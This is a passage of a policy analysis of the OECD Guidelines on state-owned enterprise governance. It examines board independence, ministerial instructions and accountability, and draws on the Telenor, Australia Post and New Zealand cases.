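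The wording is also flawed. Read literally, the definition requires freedom from material interests *or* freedom from conflicting relationships, so a minister's adviser with no financial stake would meet it. The 2023 draft clearly required both. The OECD seems to have split the sentence in two when it added clearer words about pay, which the Corporate Governance Institute at Frankfurt School had suggested. Nobody is likely to defend the literal reading, but a government could use it as a loophole.

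Only 2 of 41 jurisdictions in the OECD survey, Finland and Greece, applied a definition of independence that matched the benchmark to all their SOEs. Another 8 applied one to some of their SOEs, 26 had a definition that deviated, and 5 had neither a definition nor a practice to ensure independence. Most of the deviating definitions lacked only term limits, so the figure of 2 makes the results look worse than they are. These counts are based on the 2015 benchmark, so they don't show how many countries exclude civil servants as the 2024 text requires.

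A definition of independence has little effect unless boards must include directors who meet it. Only 15 of 48 jurisdictions required a minimum number of independent directors.

Term limits address a weakness in any test of independence. The test covers a candidate's ties before her appointment. Once on the board, even a director with no ties to the government may want a second term, and the government decides whether to nominate her again. A director serving her last permitted term no longer has that reason to please the government.

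### How long a board can resist a new government

The annotation to II.C recommends that the state remove directors only for good cause, and that it keep appointments and removals independent of elections and political cycles. It doesn't define good cause. An obvious example would be taking instructions from outsiders, for which directors can be dismissed in 23 of 42 jurisdictions in the survey. But the annotation to II.F lists the power to elect and remove directors among the basic shareholder rights that the state should exercise "fully and judiciously".

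Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the removal rule. Suppose a board has *n* seats, each director serves *T* years, and the terms are evenly staggered, so that one seat falls vacant every *T*/*n* years. A new government that can't remove anyone early needs slightly more than *n*/2 seats for a majority. It will wait about

(*n*/2) × (*T*/*n*) = *T*/2 years.

When terms are staggered, the size of a board has little effect on how long a government takes to appoint a majority. A larger board requires more appointments, but its seats also come up more often. On a board of nine with four-year terms, a seat falls vacant about every five months, and the government makes its fifth appointment after 21 to 27 months, depending on when the first vacancy occurs.

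The Guidelines mention limits on the length of terms and on reappointment, but they don't recommend staggered terms, which are only an illustration here. The table compares other arrangements for the same board.

| Rule | Time until a new government has appointed a majority |
|---|---|
| The owner can remove directors at will | One day, or as long as it takes to hold a vote |
| All terms end together, just after the government takes office | Almost immediately |
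| All terms end together, just before the government takes office | About four years |
| Staggered terms, no early departures | About two years |
| Staggered terms, and a tenth of the directors resign each year | About 20 months |

If all terms end together on a date unrelated to elections, the average wait is also *T*/2. Staggering the terms makes the wait predictable, so that one government doesn't appoint the whole board while the next appoints no one. It also prevents a government from setting a common end date just after each election, which would let every winner appoint a new board.

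Even staggered terms prevent a new government from appointing a majority of the board for only part of its time in office. Terms would have to last about eight years to deny a majority to a government that serves four, and that is a long time to keep a poor director. A shorter delay is still useful, because the government's first appointees are in a minority and have to argue their case to directors who owe the government nothing. The suspension in Brazil lasted long enough for a government to fill about three in ten seats on a board with staggered four-year terms.

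The formula also works only if the government can't change the board's size. A government that can add ten seats to a board of nine can appoint a majority at once without dismissing anyone. A rule on removal therefore needs to be paired with a rule on board size, but the Guidelines say only that boards should have no more members than they need to work effectively.

### Telenor's chair and the minister's confidence

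The Norwegian state owns about 54% of Telenor, a listed telecommunications company, and the trade ministry exercises the state's rights as owner. Telenor held 33% of VimpelCom, a mobile operator. By 2014, police in several countries were investigating whether VimpelCom had obtained licences in Uzbekistan by bribing a company that the president's daughter controlled.

Stortinget's *Åpen høring i kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen* (2016), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing, describes how slowly a warning about possible corruption reached Telenor's leaders and the ministry. In 2011 a Telenor employee on loan to VimpelCom gave the warning to managers at Telenor and to the VimpelCom directors whom Telenor had nominated. It reached Telenor's chief executive in March 2014, Telenor's board in December 2014 and the ministry in October 2015.

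Parliament's control committee held its first hearing on the case on 14 January 2015. In her opening statement, *Innledende innlegg næringsminister Monica Mæland*, Mæland (2015) told the committee that the matters under investigation were very serious and that her ministry treated them accordingly. By then, Telenor's board had received the warning, but the minister who had to answer to parliament had not.

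Sigve Brekke took over as chief executive in August. According to The Local (2015), he found documents concerning Telenor's chair, Svein Aaser, while preparing to sell the VimpelCom shares. He told the board, which considered the matter important enough to take to the minister.

Mæland met Telenor's leaders, including Aaser, in October. About a week later, on 30 October, she said she no longer had confidence in him, and he resigned immediately. According to newsinenglish.no's *Government fires Telenor chairman*, she said that she and the parliamentary committee should have had the information much earlier. She would not reveal it for fear of damaging the investigation. In a statement released by Telenor, Aaser said only that he and the ministry had held different views on the handling of VimpelCom.

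There is a case for calling this interference. A politician forced out the chair of a listed company without a shareholder vote, for reasons the other shareholders could not examine. Under Telenor's rules, a body called the corporate assembly elects the chair, as Telenor (2015) explained when it proposed a successor. Aaser had also become chair under a minister from the previous, Labour-led government.

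The law on information also supports Aaser's case. At the 2016 hearing, the lawyer Gudmund Knudsen told the committee that the ministry has no enforceable right to information from Telenor outside the shareholders' meeting, and that the board decides what to share. The Guidelines similarly recommend that the state get no more information than its shareholding entitles it to. So Mæland withdrew her confidence in Aaser partly because he had not volunteered information she had no legal right to demand.

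But Knudsen added that the law doesn't forbid a company to inform its owner, and that an owner can to some extent expect to hear about important matters, especially when parliament is holding a hearing. The board itself took the documents to the minister, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that she overrode it. The minister didn't tell Telenor to keep or sell its VimpelCom shares, or whom to hire. Two years had also passed since the change of government, so the timing doesn't suggest a post-election purge.

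Øyvind Bøhren, a finance professor at BI Norwegian Business School, told Dagens Næringsliv the next day that this looked like good, active state ownership. In his view, a majority owner has the power and the incentive to act when a board fails to inform its shareholders. He stressed that he knew the case only from the media.

Later events supported Mæland's concern but didn't establish what Aaser had done. In February 2016 VimpelCom agreed to pay $795 million in fines and forfeitures to the American and Dutch authorities. In April the consultancy Deloitte reported that it had found no Telenor employees involved in corruption, but that the company had internal weaknesses, including in how it handled the 2011 warning. Telenor's finance director and legal director left the same day.

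On balance, the state acted properly as an owner, though informally. Replacing a chair is one of the few powers the state keeps under arm's-length ownership, and withholding relevant information during a parliamentary inquiry would be good cause to use it, if the minister's account is right. The state could have asked for an extraordinary shareholders' meeting instead. Tore Bråthen, a law professor, reminded the committee that owners make decisions at such meetings and that "steering signals" from a ministry have no legal force. A meeting would have taken longer, but it would have given the other shareholders a chance to question the state and Aaser a chance to reply.

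The informal route disadvantaged those shareholders. Dagens Næringsliv also reported that the Oslo stock exchange had asked Telenor whether the ministry had received inside information. The exchange's spokesman said that giving one shareholder confidential information isn't necessarily illegal if that shareholder has a legitimate claim to it.

Aaser's case also shows how little a fixed term protects a chair when the majority owner publicly loses confidence in him. He could perhaps have stayed and forced a vote, but he would have been leading the board against the wishes of the holder of 54% of the shares. Another minister could remove a chair for a bad reason in the same way. She would be deterred mainly by the political damage, which depends on whether parliament and the press ask for her reasons, as they did here.

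The succession did follow the formal process. The nomination committee assessed candidates, and the corporate assembly elected Gunn Wærsted on 17 December (Telenor, 2015). She took over in January, eleven weeks after Aaser left. Years later, days before stepping down, Wærsted complained that a new government policy intruded on the board's responsibility for executive pay and recruitment (Inside Telecom, *Wærsted hardt ut mot ny statlig eierstyring*). At least one Telenor director declined re-election because they disagreed with the state over how it exercised its ownership. An advantage of recruiting directors who don't need the job is that they can put pressure on an owner by leaving.

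### Whether merit hides patronage or an elite

Merit is harder to check than political office because it requires judgement, which the assessors can skew. A ministry that already has a candidate in mind can write the skills profile to fit her. It can also choose the members of the nomination committee, or keep a database of qualified people who are friends of the party. None of this breaks the ban on politicians, since a loyal banker or lawyer may never have held office. Formal procedure can even make patronage harder to challenge, because the minister can cite the committee's recommendation.

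Honest selection on merit can also draw from a narrow group. The OECD lists business acumen, financial literacy and audit experience among the core competences, and advises governments to recruit independent directors of commercial SOEs from the private sector. People who fit this description tend to have had similar careers and often know each other. Aaser had been chief executive of DNB, a bank that the Norwegian state controls. Wærsted had been an executive at the same bank, chaired the state oil company Petoro, and had sat on the boards of Statoil and Statkraft, two more companies under state control. Both were plainly qualified. Their careers are consistent with a closed circle, but two chairs of one company in a small country don't prove that one exists.

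Low pay may narrow the pool of candidates further. The OECD found that SOE board members generally earn well below private-sector levels, which has hampered recruitment in several countries. The Guidelines note that prestige and access to networks partly make up for this. Those rewards are presumably worth most to people already in business circles, and the low fee matters least to the well off. A mid-career nurse or engineer might find it hard to serve for that fee.

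As remedies, the Guidelines encourage diversity of gender, age, region, profession and education, and accept employee representatives on boards where national law or custom provides for them. Governments have mostly acted on gender, with 28 of 48 jurisdictions setting targets. In Australia, which aims for women to hold half of all government board positions, their share rose from 42.7% in 2017 to 51.6% in 2023. This widens the pool in one respect, but women with the same careers as the men they replace won't bring a different view of the company's purpose.

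The merit requirement is worth keeping, because without it ministers could appoint allies without giving any reason, but the judgement of merit should be easier to check. If the ownership entity publishes the skills profile before the search begins and later explains how the chosen candidate fits it, outsiders can spot a profile written for one person or a candidate who doesn't match. The OECD asks for information about candidates before the vote but doesn't clearly ask governments to publish the profile. A government could also disclose when a minister picks someone the nomination committee didn't recommend.

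Answering the complaint about a narrow elite requires changing the skills profile, because even a fully transparent search for former bank executives will produce former bank executives. A railway that runs trains to remote towns as a public service could ask for a director who knows those towns, which would be a relevant qualification under Guideline VI.C. Such a director would still have to act for the company as a whole. If she has a direct interest in its operations that impairs her judgement, she may not count as independent, but VI.D requires only some directors to be independent.

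## What ministers may tell the company to do

After appointing a board, the state may still want the company to do particular things. The Guidelines let the state express these wishes as a shareholder, through channels that others can check afterwards, but limit how detailed the wishes may be.

### The permitted channels

The state has four proper ways to influence what a company does:

- **The ownership policy** covers all the state's companies. It is the place for general aims, such as cutting emissions or keeping an industry under national ownership.
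- **The owner's expectations** are addressed to one company's board. Under Guideline II.F.3 they start from a mandate, a short statement of the company's main activities and long-term objectives, and add specific targets, such as a rate of return. Some governments put them in a letter and others in a performance contract.
- **Votes at the shareholders' meeting** settle what company law leaves to the owners, including the election of directors, dividends and extraordinary transactions. II.F.1 asks the state to use its votes, and the annotation adds that it should explain itself if it doesn't.
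- **Dialogue with the board** should typically go through the chair, under II.C and VI.F.

The expectations matter most in practice, because a government has to choose between its aims when it sets expectations. The OECD asks the state to indicate its priorities and clarify how the company should handle trade-offs, for example between profit and job security. If a government asks a power company for high returns, low prices and no redundancies, the board has to guess which matters most, and the minister has an excuse to intervene whenever it guesses wrong.

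Written expectations also restrain the company. The OECD warns against giving SOEs "excessive autonomy" in setting their own objectives or deciding how much public service to provide.

A state that owns only part of a company generally can't impose a mandate on it and has to communicate its expectations as any large shareholder would. If the state wants the company to pursue a public policy objective that hasn't already been disclosed, the shareholders should approve it at their meeting.

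### Where instructions have to stop

Guideline II.B gives SOEs "full operational autonomy" to meet the owner's expectations. The Guidelines don't define "operational", but the annotation to II.C gives one example: the state should not direct a company's hiring decisions.

The state should not use officials on the board to get around this limit. If a ministry wants the company to serve a policy, the ownership entity should write the policy into the company's objectives, where the whole board can see it.

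The state also should not keep rewriting the objectives. II.B requires a fundamental change of mission first. The annotation is looser. It discourages frequent changes but accepts that "changing circumstances" may sometimes require new objectives. One way to reconcile the two is to keep the mandate fixed and let the yearly targets change, though a minister could still do a lot of steering through those targets.

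The most useful rule on instructions is a sentence in the annotation to II.C, where the OECD recommends that the state publicly specify the areas and types of decisions in which the ownership entity may give instructions. Some instructions are therefore legitimate, but the chair can treat a minister's demand as only an opinion if it isn't on the published list. The OECD doesn't say what the list should contain, so a government could publish a very long one, although that would conflict with the ban on operational decisions.

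The Guidelines also recommend keeping accurate records of communication between the ownership entity and the company, and giving the company an established channel to seek advice or report the problem if a government representative oversteps.

### Who hires the chief executive

A chief executive who owes her job to a minister will find it hard to refuse his requests, even those the published list doesn't allow. Guideline VI.B therefore gives the board the power to appoint and remove the chief executive. The OECD argues that a board without this power can't fully monitor management or take responsibility for the company's results. The board may consult the owner, but it should keep ultimate responsibility for the choice.

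The annotation includes a fallback for governments that insist on a decisive role in choosing the chief executive of a wholly owned company. The board should still lead a competitive selection based on professional criteria, and the chief executive's term should not follow the election cycle. A minister could then choose from a shortlist drawn up by the board.

In the OECD's 2024 survey, 60% of jurisdictions expected boards to appoint the chief executive and decide on dismissal. In the others, a line ministry or the office of the head of government usually held that power.

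Boards have slightly more say over strategy. Of 40 jurisdictions, 67% left it wholly to the board, 20% let the board set it subject to shareholder approval, and 13% did not let boards set it autonomously. All 42 jurisdictions that answered a related question expected boards to formulate, approve and monitor strategy, but jurisdictions differ over who makes the final decision.

Shareholder approval of the strategy does not clearly breach the Guidelines, under which the board guides strategy within the owner's broad expectations. Approval is at least a formal step that leaves a record. The 13% in which the board can't set the strategy are harder to defend, because it is unfair to hold the board responsible for the results.

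The survey also found that ministries often deal directly with management. In around half of the jurisdictions, the chief executive was the main contact or shared that role with the chair. This is convenient, but it can leave the board unaware of what the owner has asked for.

### A plant that loses 40 million a year

Suppose a power company earns €200 million a year from most of its business and loses €40 million on an old plant that supplies a remote region. The state owns 60% of the shares and private investors own 40%. The board wants to close the plant, and we assume that closing it would cost nothing. The energy minister wants to keep it open.

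He could phone the chief executive. If she gives in, the company earns €160 million instead of €200 million. Assuming it pays out all its profit, the treasury loses €24 million a year in dividends and the private investors lose €16 million. The expense does not appear in any budget. To the board, the chief executive appears to have changed her mind. If the company later does badly, she and the minister can blame each other, he in public and she in private.

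He could instead ask the government to make the region's supply a public service obligation. Under Guideline III.C, the state should identify the obligation openly, keep the obligation's costs and revenue separate from the rest of the business, and fund the net cost separately. The compensation should cover only efficiently incurred costs. If a review finds that a well-run plant would lose €30 million, the state pays €30 million, and the company has to eliminate or absorb the other €10 million.

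Putting a price on the obligation also lets people compare it with alternatives. A legislator who sees €30 million in the budget can ask whether a cable to the region would cost less. Legislators can't make this comparison when a minister imposes the obligation by telephone, because its cost doesn't appear in the budget.

The third route is a general law, such as one forbidding electricity producers to close a plant without the regulator's permission. It would also bind private producers, so the state would not be using its ownership. But the law might also keep open two private plants that the minister never cared about and that lose €10 million each, raising the total cost to €60 million. A law that applied only to the one plant would in effect be a public service obligation, and the state should fund it as one.

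| | Call to the chief executive | Funded public service obligation | General law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The treasury (€24m) and private investors (€16m), through lower dividends | Taxpayers (€30m); the company bears any avoidable loss | All producers with such plants, and probably their customers |
| Who knows | The minister and the chief executive | The board, the legislature, investors and competitors | Everyone |
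| Who answers for it | Nobody clearly | The government for the obligation and its price; the board for delivery | The legislature for the law; the regulator for applying it |

The second route depends on why the minister wants the plant. If the region has plenty of electricity from other sources and he only wants to save 400 jobs, the plant doesn't qualify as a public service obligation. Saving jobs could still be a public policy objective, which the state should publish and link to the company's main business.

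The Guidelines are less clear about who should pay for such an objective. The funding rule in III.C covers only public service obligations. Under III.F.4, the rest of the business should earn returns comparable to those of private competitors, which is hard to do while running a plant at a loss. But a subsidy for the plant could give it an unfair advantage over private producers, which governments should avoid under III.F.2. The plant costs €40 million a year, or €100,000 for each of its 400 workers, so the government might do better to help them directly.

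### New Zealand's written notices

New Zealand's *State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986* put many of the Guidelines' ideas into law almost 20 years before their first edition. It makes running a successful business the principal objective of every state enterprise. The board makes or authorises all operating decisions, in line with a "statement of corporate intent". The board drafts this statement each year to cover the next three years, and ministers may comment on it.

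Two shareholding ministers, the finance minister and the minister responsible for the company, can override the board on two matters. They can set the dividend, and they can order the board to add certain kinds of provision to the statement of corporate intent or remove them, including objectives, the scope of the company's activities and performance targets. They must consult the board first and give the order in writing. The responsible minister must then lay a copy before parliament within 12 sitting days.

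This power is broader than it looks, because "objectives" and "scope" could cover a lot. Ministers could perhaps order the power company to include supplying the remote region among its activities, but they would have to do it publicly. If the government wants a state enterprise to provide goods or services to anyone, section 7 of the Act also requires the two to sign an agreement under which the government pays "the whole or part" of the price.

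The words "or part" weaken the rule. A government could pay €1 million towards the plant's €40 million loss and comply with the section, whereas the OECD wants it to compensate the company adequately for the net cost. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the statement of corporate intent to list any activities for which the board seeks compensation, even if the government has not agreed to pay. This list is not among the provisions that ministers can order the board to remove, and the board must publish the statement online.

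### Norway's general meeting

Norway relies on ordinary company law, so a company such as Telenor must follow the minister's wishes as owner only if the general meeting adopts them.

This rule protects private investors fairly well, because they receive notice of the meeting and can vote against the state's proposal. If the state owns every share, the minister can effectively pass a resolution alone, so the rule mainly ensures that there is a formal resolution with the minister's name on it.

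New Zealand therefore restricts the content of ministers' orders, while Norway mostly restricts the procedure for giving them. In its benchmarking, the OECD gave both countries its top rating for how they define companies' objectives, which fits its outcomes-based approach. Norway also got the top rating for the point of contact between state and board, where New Zealand was rated one grade lower.

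### Australia Post, 22 October 2020

Australia's postal company had legal protection much like New Zealand's. Under the Australian Postal Corporation Act 1989, the board appoints the managing director, who holds office for as long as the board wishes. Section 49 lets the communications minister, after consulting the board, give it written directions in the public interest. The minister must lay these before parliament within 15 sitting days. Under section 50, Australia Post is not otherwise subject to government direction unless legislation provides for it.

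On 22 October 2020 the chief executive, Christine Holgate, told a Senate hearing that the company had rewarded four employees with Cartier watches for a lucrative deal in 2018. The watches were worth nearly A$20,000 in total, according to The Conversation. Prime Minister Scott Morrison told parliament the same day that she had been instructed to stand aside and that, if she didn't wish to do so, "she can go".

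The Senate Environment and Communications References Committee's *Australia Post* (2021) reconstructs that afternoon from telephone logs, emails and testimony. The communications minister, Paul Fletcher, rang the company's chair, Lucio Di Bartolomeo. He said that he was starting an investigation and would like Holgate to stand aside while it ran. The chair questioned whether this was necessary. The rest happened within about an hour:

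- 4.45 pm: the chair joined a call with the board for about 12 minutes.
- 5.00 pm: he rang Fletcher.
- About 5.25 pm: Fletcher and the finance minister announced that Holgate would be standing aside.
- About 5.50 pm: Holgate agreed to stand aside, according to the chair. She denied it.
- 5.53 pm: Holgate emailed the chair to ask for two weeks' annual leave instead.

The board took no legal advice that day and did not look at Holgate's contract. A barrister who advised her argued that the contract allowed the company to suspend her only during its own disciplinary investigation, and the ministers' departments were running this one. If he was right and she had not agreed to the suspension, the company had breached her contract to do what a minister wanted. She resigned soon afterwards.

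Morrison had called it an instruction, but Di Bartolomeo told the senators that he took it as a request. "We didn't take it as a direction, but we understood what was said," he said. A second Senate committee, which scrutinises delegated legislation, found no sign of a formal direction under section 49 that day or at any time in the previous ten years.

The Senate committee concluded that the board acted because the ministers instructed or requested it to, not because of any concern about Holgate's performance. It believed that she had no choice and that the directors may have been derelict in their duty. It called for an apology, an investigation into whether the instruction was lawful, and a "re-set" of the relationship between the government and the company. The New Daily (2021) reported that the committee also described Morrison's remark in parliament as an "improper threat".

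The inquiry was partisan. Labor and Green senators had the majority, and the government's senators refused to endorse the main recommendations, calling them "highly politicised", according to SBS. But the call times come from telephone logs and Morrison's words from the parliamentary record, so the basic account doesn't depend on the senators' politics.

The recommendations had little visible effect on the government. The Morrison government declined to respond. Under Labor, the Australian Government (2024) published a formal response in which it noted every recommendation and said that too much time had passed for a substantive reply. The response did not address whether the instruction had been lawful.

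Morrison argued that any shareholder would have insisted on the same thing. A private majority owner might have been furious about the watches and told the chair so. But under the Guidelines the board decides what happens to a chief executive, and an owner who loses confidence in the board's judgement can try to replace directors for good cause. In the Telenor affair, the Norwegian minister withdrew her confidence in the chair, who answers to the owners. The Australian ministers bypassed the board to act against its employee, the chief executive, and announced the result before the point at which the chair claimed to have her consent.

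Fletcher used the recommended channel by ringing the chair rather than the chief executive. The OECD's later benchmarking gave Australia its top rating for the point of contact between state and board. But a minister can still make an improper demand through the right channel, and this kind of rating won't detect it.

The public may not have known who all the shareholder ministers were. The Australian Greens' *Call for Senate Committee to reconvene questioning on Holgate sacking* (August 2022) cited revelations that Morrison had secretly been one at the time. A published list of permitted instructions is of limited use unless it also names the people who may give them.

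### Pressure that leaves no trace

Rules about instructions may not matter if a minister can get his way without giving one. Ten years without a formal direction to Australia Post could mean that ministers left the company alone, or that they got their way without one.

The rules may even encourage ministers to apply pressure informally, such as by telephone, to avoid the requirements for formal directions. A minister who uses section 49 has to consult the board, put the direction in writing and defend it in parliament. The Act as originally passed also had a section on reimbursing the cost of complying with directions (Federal Register of Legislation, 1989).

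Call logs from October 2020 showed who rang whom and for how long, but the content of the calls remained in dispute. The senators knew to ask for the logs because the prime minister had announced the result in parliament, and a minister who had made no public announcement would probably have avoided an inquiry.

Even so, the rules can help a chair who wants to resist a minister's request. Senators asked Di Bartolomeo whether he could have told the minister to submit a formal direction. He replied, "No. We hadn't got the law books out." With a published list of permitted instructions, he could have said, without looking up the law, that standing down the chief executive was the board's decision, and asked for anything further in writing. Some ministers would then drop the request rather than sign it.

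The recommendation on record-keeping has two gaps that a government could close. Read literally, it covers only communication between the company and the ownership entity, so it doesn't apply to a call from a prime minister or party official who has no ownership role. It also leaves open who should keep the record. The company should keep its own, because a minister can influence what his ministry writes down.

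Banning informal contact would go too far, because an owner that communicates only by formal letter may learn of trouble very late, as the Norwegian ministry did with Telenor. Australia Post's *Shareholder Communication Program*, last updated in December 2023, provides for quarterly meetings, regular teleconferences and day-to-day answers to "ad hoc and informal queries" from ministers' offices. These channels mostly inform the owner, which is reasonable, but the programme has no rule on recording the informal exchanges or on what the company should do if a query turns into a demand.

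If a board guesses what the minister wants and does it unasked, there is no instruction to record. The only defence is directors who don't fear for their seats and a chief executive who depends on them rather than the minister. The objection is therefore partly right. The rules on instructions make pressure riskier for the minister and easier to refuse, but they can't protect a company whose board would rather comply.

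### What an emergency allows

The Guidelines say little about emergencies. The annotation to I.C says that governments should generally avoid ad hoc interventions, but that these can be necessary, for example to provide emergency financial support. The government should disclose any ad hoc change to its ownership policy when it makes the change, and give its reasons. A crisis measure should include a plan for review and exit from the start, so that it doesn't turn into permanent support.

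The annotations to III.F add that emergency loans or capital should be transparent, targeted and limited in time, and should not distort competition. The government should also look for less distorting ways to achieve the same goal. These conditions suit a situation like a pandemic grounding a state airline, when the airline needs cash and its competitors worry about unfair help.

The OECD Guidelines are less helpful when the government needs the company to act at once. Suppose a cold winter leaves the country short of electricity and the minister wants the old plant to run at full power tonight. The Guidelines don't lift the ban on operational instructions in an emergency, define an emergency, or say who may declare one. The words "such as" before the example of financial support leave room for other interventions, but a minister could stretch them to cover almost anything.

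Ministers are safest using powers that apply to every company. The Guidelines don't override national law, so a regulator or an emergency statute can require all power plants to run, whoever owns them. This also avoids favouring the state's own company. It works only if such a law already exists and the regulator understands the plant well enough to give a sensible order.

If it doesn't, a power of direction like Australia's would be more useful than New Zealand's. Section 49 covers how the company performs its functions, apart from its prices, so a minister could probably use it for an urgent operational matter. New Zealand's notices cover only dividends and the statement of corporate intent. In both countries the minister must consult the board first, which could take an hour, but doesn't have to inform parliament until after the direction takes effect. Parliament can examine the written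 direction a few weeks later. A government can therefore act quickly in an emergency and still leave a record of who gave the order.

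## How the owner and the board are held to account

When ministers leave a company to its board, they and the public still need to know how the company is doing. The Guidelines therefore replace direct control with reporting. Auditors report to the board, the board to the ownership entity, and the ownership entity to the legislature.

### The listed-company standard

Under Chapter V of the Guidelines, SOEs should meet the same accounting, disclosure, compliance and auditing standards as listed companies. The OECD wants them to be at least as accountable to the public as a listed company is to its shareholders. Stock exchange rules alone would not achieve this, because 91 of the 126 SOEs among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue are unlisted.

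Large SOEs, and those that the state owns mainly for policy reasons, should disclose more than small SOEs without policy objectives. Any SOE may withhold information to protect essential confidentiality or to avoid a disadvantage against private competitors.

The disclosure standard is written for investors and doesn't fully serve the public. Companies have to disclose what is "material", which the annotation to V.A defines as information likely to affect an investor's decisions or view of the company's value. If the imaginary railway runs older, less reliable trains to remote towns, its value may hardly change, even though people in those towns care a great deal. Under V.A, disclosure "may include" matters of significant concern to the general public, so a government could treat disclosing them as optional.

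### From the auditors to the board

Internal auditors check a company's risk management, controls and reporting. Under V.C they report directly to the board and its audit committee, with full access to the company's records. If the railway's managers book commuter costs to the remote service so that the state pays for them, an internal auditor who notices can tell the board without asking the managers first.

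In the OECD's 2024 survey, 33 of 43 jurisdictions required internal audit in large or listed SOEs. That figure may be slightly high. According to the OECD's 2025 report on its anti-corruption guidelines, 8 of 35 member countries required it in every SOE, 15 required it only in large or listed ones, and the other 12 had no such rule or no clear one.

Some of these auditors are also less independent than V.C recommends. In Bulgaria, they may report to the chief executive instead of the board. In a minority of jurisdictions, a state or ministry audit department can take the place of the company's own auditors, which lets a ministry look directly into operations it is supposed to leave to the board.

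An outside auditor then examines the annual accounts. Under V.D, the auditor must be independent of the company and its large shareholders, including the state. It is good practice for an independent audit committee to recommend the auditor and shareholders to approve the choice. State audit offices are no substitute, because they follow public money rather than the operations of the whole company. Yet state controls replaced the independent audit in 15% of the jurisdictions surveyed in 2024. Only 56% of 34 OECD members required an independent external audit for all their SOEs.

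An external audit gives reasonable assurance that the accounts are fair. It doesn't show whether the company did what the state owns it for.

### What the company publishes

Outsiders have to judge that from the company's own disclosures. V.A lists ten kinds of information, three of which matter most for arm's-length ownership.

| Subject | What the company should publish | What an outsider could then check |
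|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The owner's mandate, results against it, how the company handles conflicting aims, and the cost and funding of public service obligations | Whether the railway kept the remote trains running, and at what price |
| State support | Grants, loans and guarantees from the state, commitments the state has made for the company, and payments to the state | Whether cheap state credit explains the profit |
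| Board selection | Directors' qualifications, the selection process, their posts in other companies or the state, and which of them count as independent | Whether a new director also works for the ministry |

The OECD calls these items examples and adjusts them to a company's size, so a government can leave some out and still claim to comply.

National disclosure rules also tend to be looser than they sound. In the 2024 survey, 40 of 43 jurisdictions required SOEs to disclose something about pay, but most SOEs publish one total for the whole board. Of 34 OECD members, 30 required at least some of their SOEs to report material risks. This doesn't show an increase from 2017, as the OECD suggests, because the 2017 figure of 34% is the share of SOEs that disclosed such risks, not the share of governments that required disclosure.

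### What the owner does with it

Guideline II.F.4 recommends reporting systems that let the ownership entity monitor companies regularly, without waiting for the annual accounts. The annotation suggests comparing the companies with similar businesses at home and abroad. This matters most for monopolies, whose customers can't show dissatisfaction by leaving. Guideline II.F.5 recommends a disclosure policy that sets out what companies must publish and where.

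Under II.F.6 the owner should also stay in touch with external auditors and state controllers, where the law and the size of its stake allow. If the company has private shareholders, the auditor must not give the state privileged information. Even in a wholly owned company, this contact shouldn't replace the board's responsibility for the audit.

According to the 2025 report, many governments have rules for their companies but don't know what effect the rules have. The figures are shares of the 27 governments that responded.

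| Rule | Have the rule | Follow it up |
|---|---|---|
| SOEs must have risk management systems | 81% | 41% assess the state's own overall risk from owning SOEs |
| SOEs must report on compliance with integrity expectations | 74% | 26% track how many SOEs comply |
| A formal process governs changes to a company's mandate or objectives | 78% | 33% track how often such changes happen |
| Directors and executives must declare assets and interests | 70% | 22% of ownership entities track whether they do |

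A few governments considered the number of mandate changes too sensitive to share with the OECD, so they may know more than they reported. The report rated both the exercise of ownership and the accountability of SOEs and the state as "partly implemented". It rated the integrity of the state and measures inside companies higher, as "largely implemented", so governments seem to find it easier to write rules for companies than to check on them.

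### The annual report on all SOEs

A citizen is unlikely to read the accounts of fifty companies. V.E therefore recommends that the ownership entity publish one report a year on all economically significant SOEs, covering their value, financial results, boards and progress on public policy objectives. Costa Rica's 2021 report, for example, warned that the tax debt of the state liquor factory might become a liability "that all Costa Ricans would pay".

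In the OECD's 2024 survey, 64% of jurisdictions produced an aggregate report. Of these, 59% covered all their SOEs (about 38% of all jurisdictions), and 37% included the full range of financial and non-financial information (about 24% of all jurisdictions). According to Lithuania's Governance Coordination Centre, the OECD has shown its working group preliminary results from a 2026 survey, so newer figures should follow.

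Ghana published its latest report in August 2026. GNA's *State-Owned Enterprises revenue reach GHC176.43 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the 162 entities covered made a combined net profit of 19.8 billion cedis in 2025, after a loss of 2.25 billion the year before. A total like this can't show whether most entities improved or one large company recovered, so the OECD also wants results for individual companies.

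### Legislators and secrets

Guideline II.E makes the ownership entity accountable to bodies that represent the public, usually the legislature. The entity should report on its own performance as an owner as well as on the SOEs. SOEs also remain accountable to legislators, and the OECD warns that having an ownership entity between them should not weaken that accountability.

Legislators mostly judge decisions after they are made. The OECD would limit their prior approval to significant changes in the ownership policy or the size of the state sector, and to significant transactions. If they had to approve every decision, the ownership entity would lose its autonomy and political bargaining would return through parliament.

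The annotation to II.E recommends special procedures, such as closed hearings, for confidential matters. A closed hearing might have helped in the Telenor affair, in which the minister forced out the chair but refused to reveal what she had learned for fear of damaging an investigation. She could perhaps have told a few legislators in private, and they could have judged whether her reasons were good.

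When hearings are closed, legislators who learn of a serious failure may be unable to tell voters, and a government can use confidentiality to hide embarrassing information. The Guidelines don't say who decides what is confidential. The committee would be a safer choice than the minister or the company, particularly where secrecy is routine, as in much AI development.

### Courts, complaints and penalties

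Guideline III.B recommends that competitors, employees, customers, suppliers and affected communities have access to unbiased courts, mediation or arbitration if the company has violated their rights, so they don't have to rely on legislators. They should be able to sue both the company and the state as its owner, without fearing retaliation from the state. For example, a rival train operator could sue a state-owned railway for blocking its access to a station.

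But a court needs a legal right to enforce. A taxpayer who thinks that the railway wastes money usually has none, so litigation protects people with a specific grievance much better than it protects the public as owner. Governments don't often seek outside help in other ways. In the 2025 report, only 41% of respondents had ownership entities or SOEs that had consulted or worked with stakeholders on integrity in the past four years. (One paragraph of the report says "more than half", which contradicts its own figure.)

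A company may need to complain about an official who oversteps. The Guidelines recommend a channel for such complaints but don't say who should run it. A channel that led to the responsible minister would not have helped Australia Post's chair, because that minister was applying the pressure. A state auditor or a parliamentary committee would be a better recipient. Whistleblower rules may help individuals. Of the governments in the 2025 report, 89% protected ownership entity staff who report irregular practices, and a slightly smaller share protected people in the companies.

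A director who gives in to outside pressure can be dismissed in 23 of 42 jurisdictions in the OECD's 2024 survey. Fines or forfeiture are possible in 11 and imprisonment in 9, and many jurisdictions listed other consequences, such as civil liability.

The survey covered only penalties for the director. The minister who made the improper request may face no penalty unless the request also broke a law on corruption or misuse of office. Penalties for directors therefore encourage them to refuse such requests more than they deter ministers from making them.

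### Whether insulated boards weaken democracy

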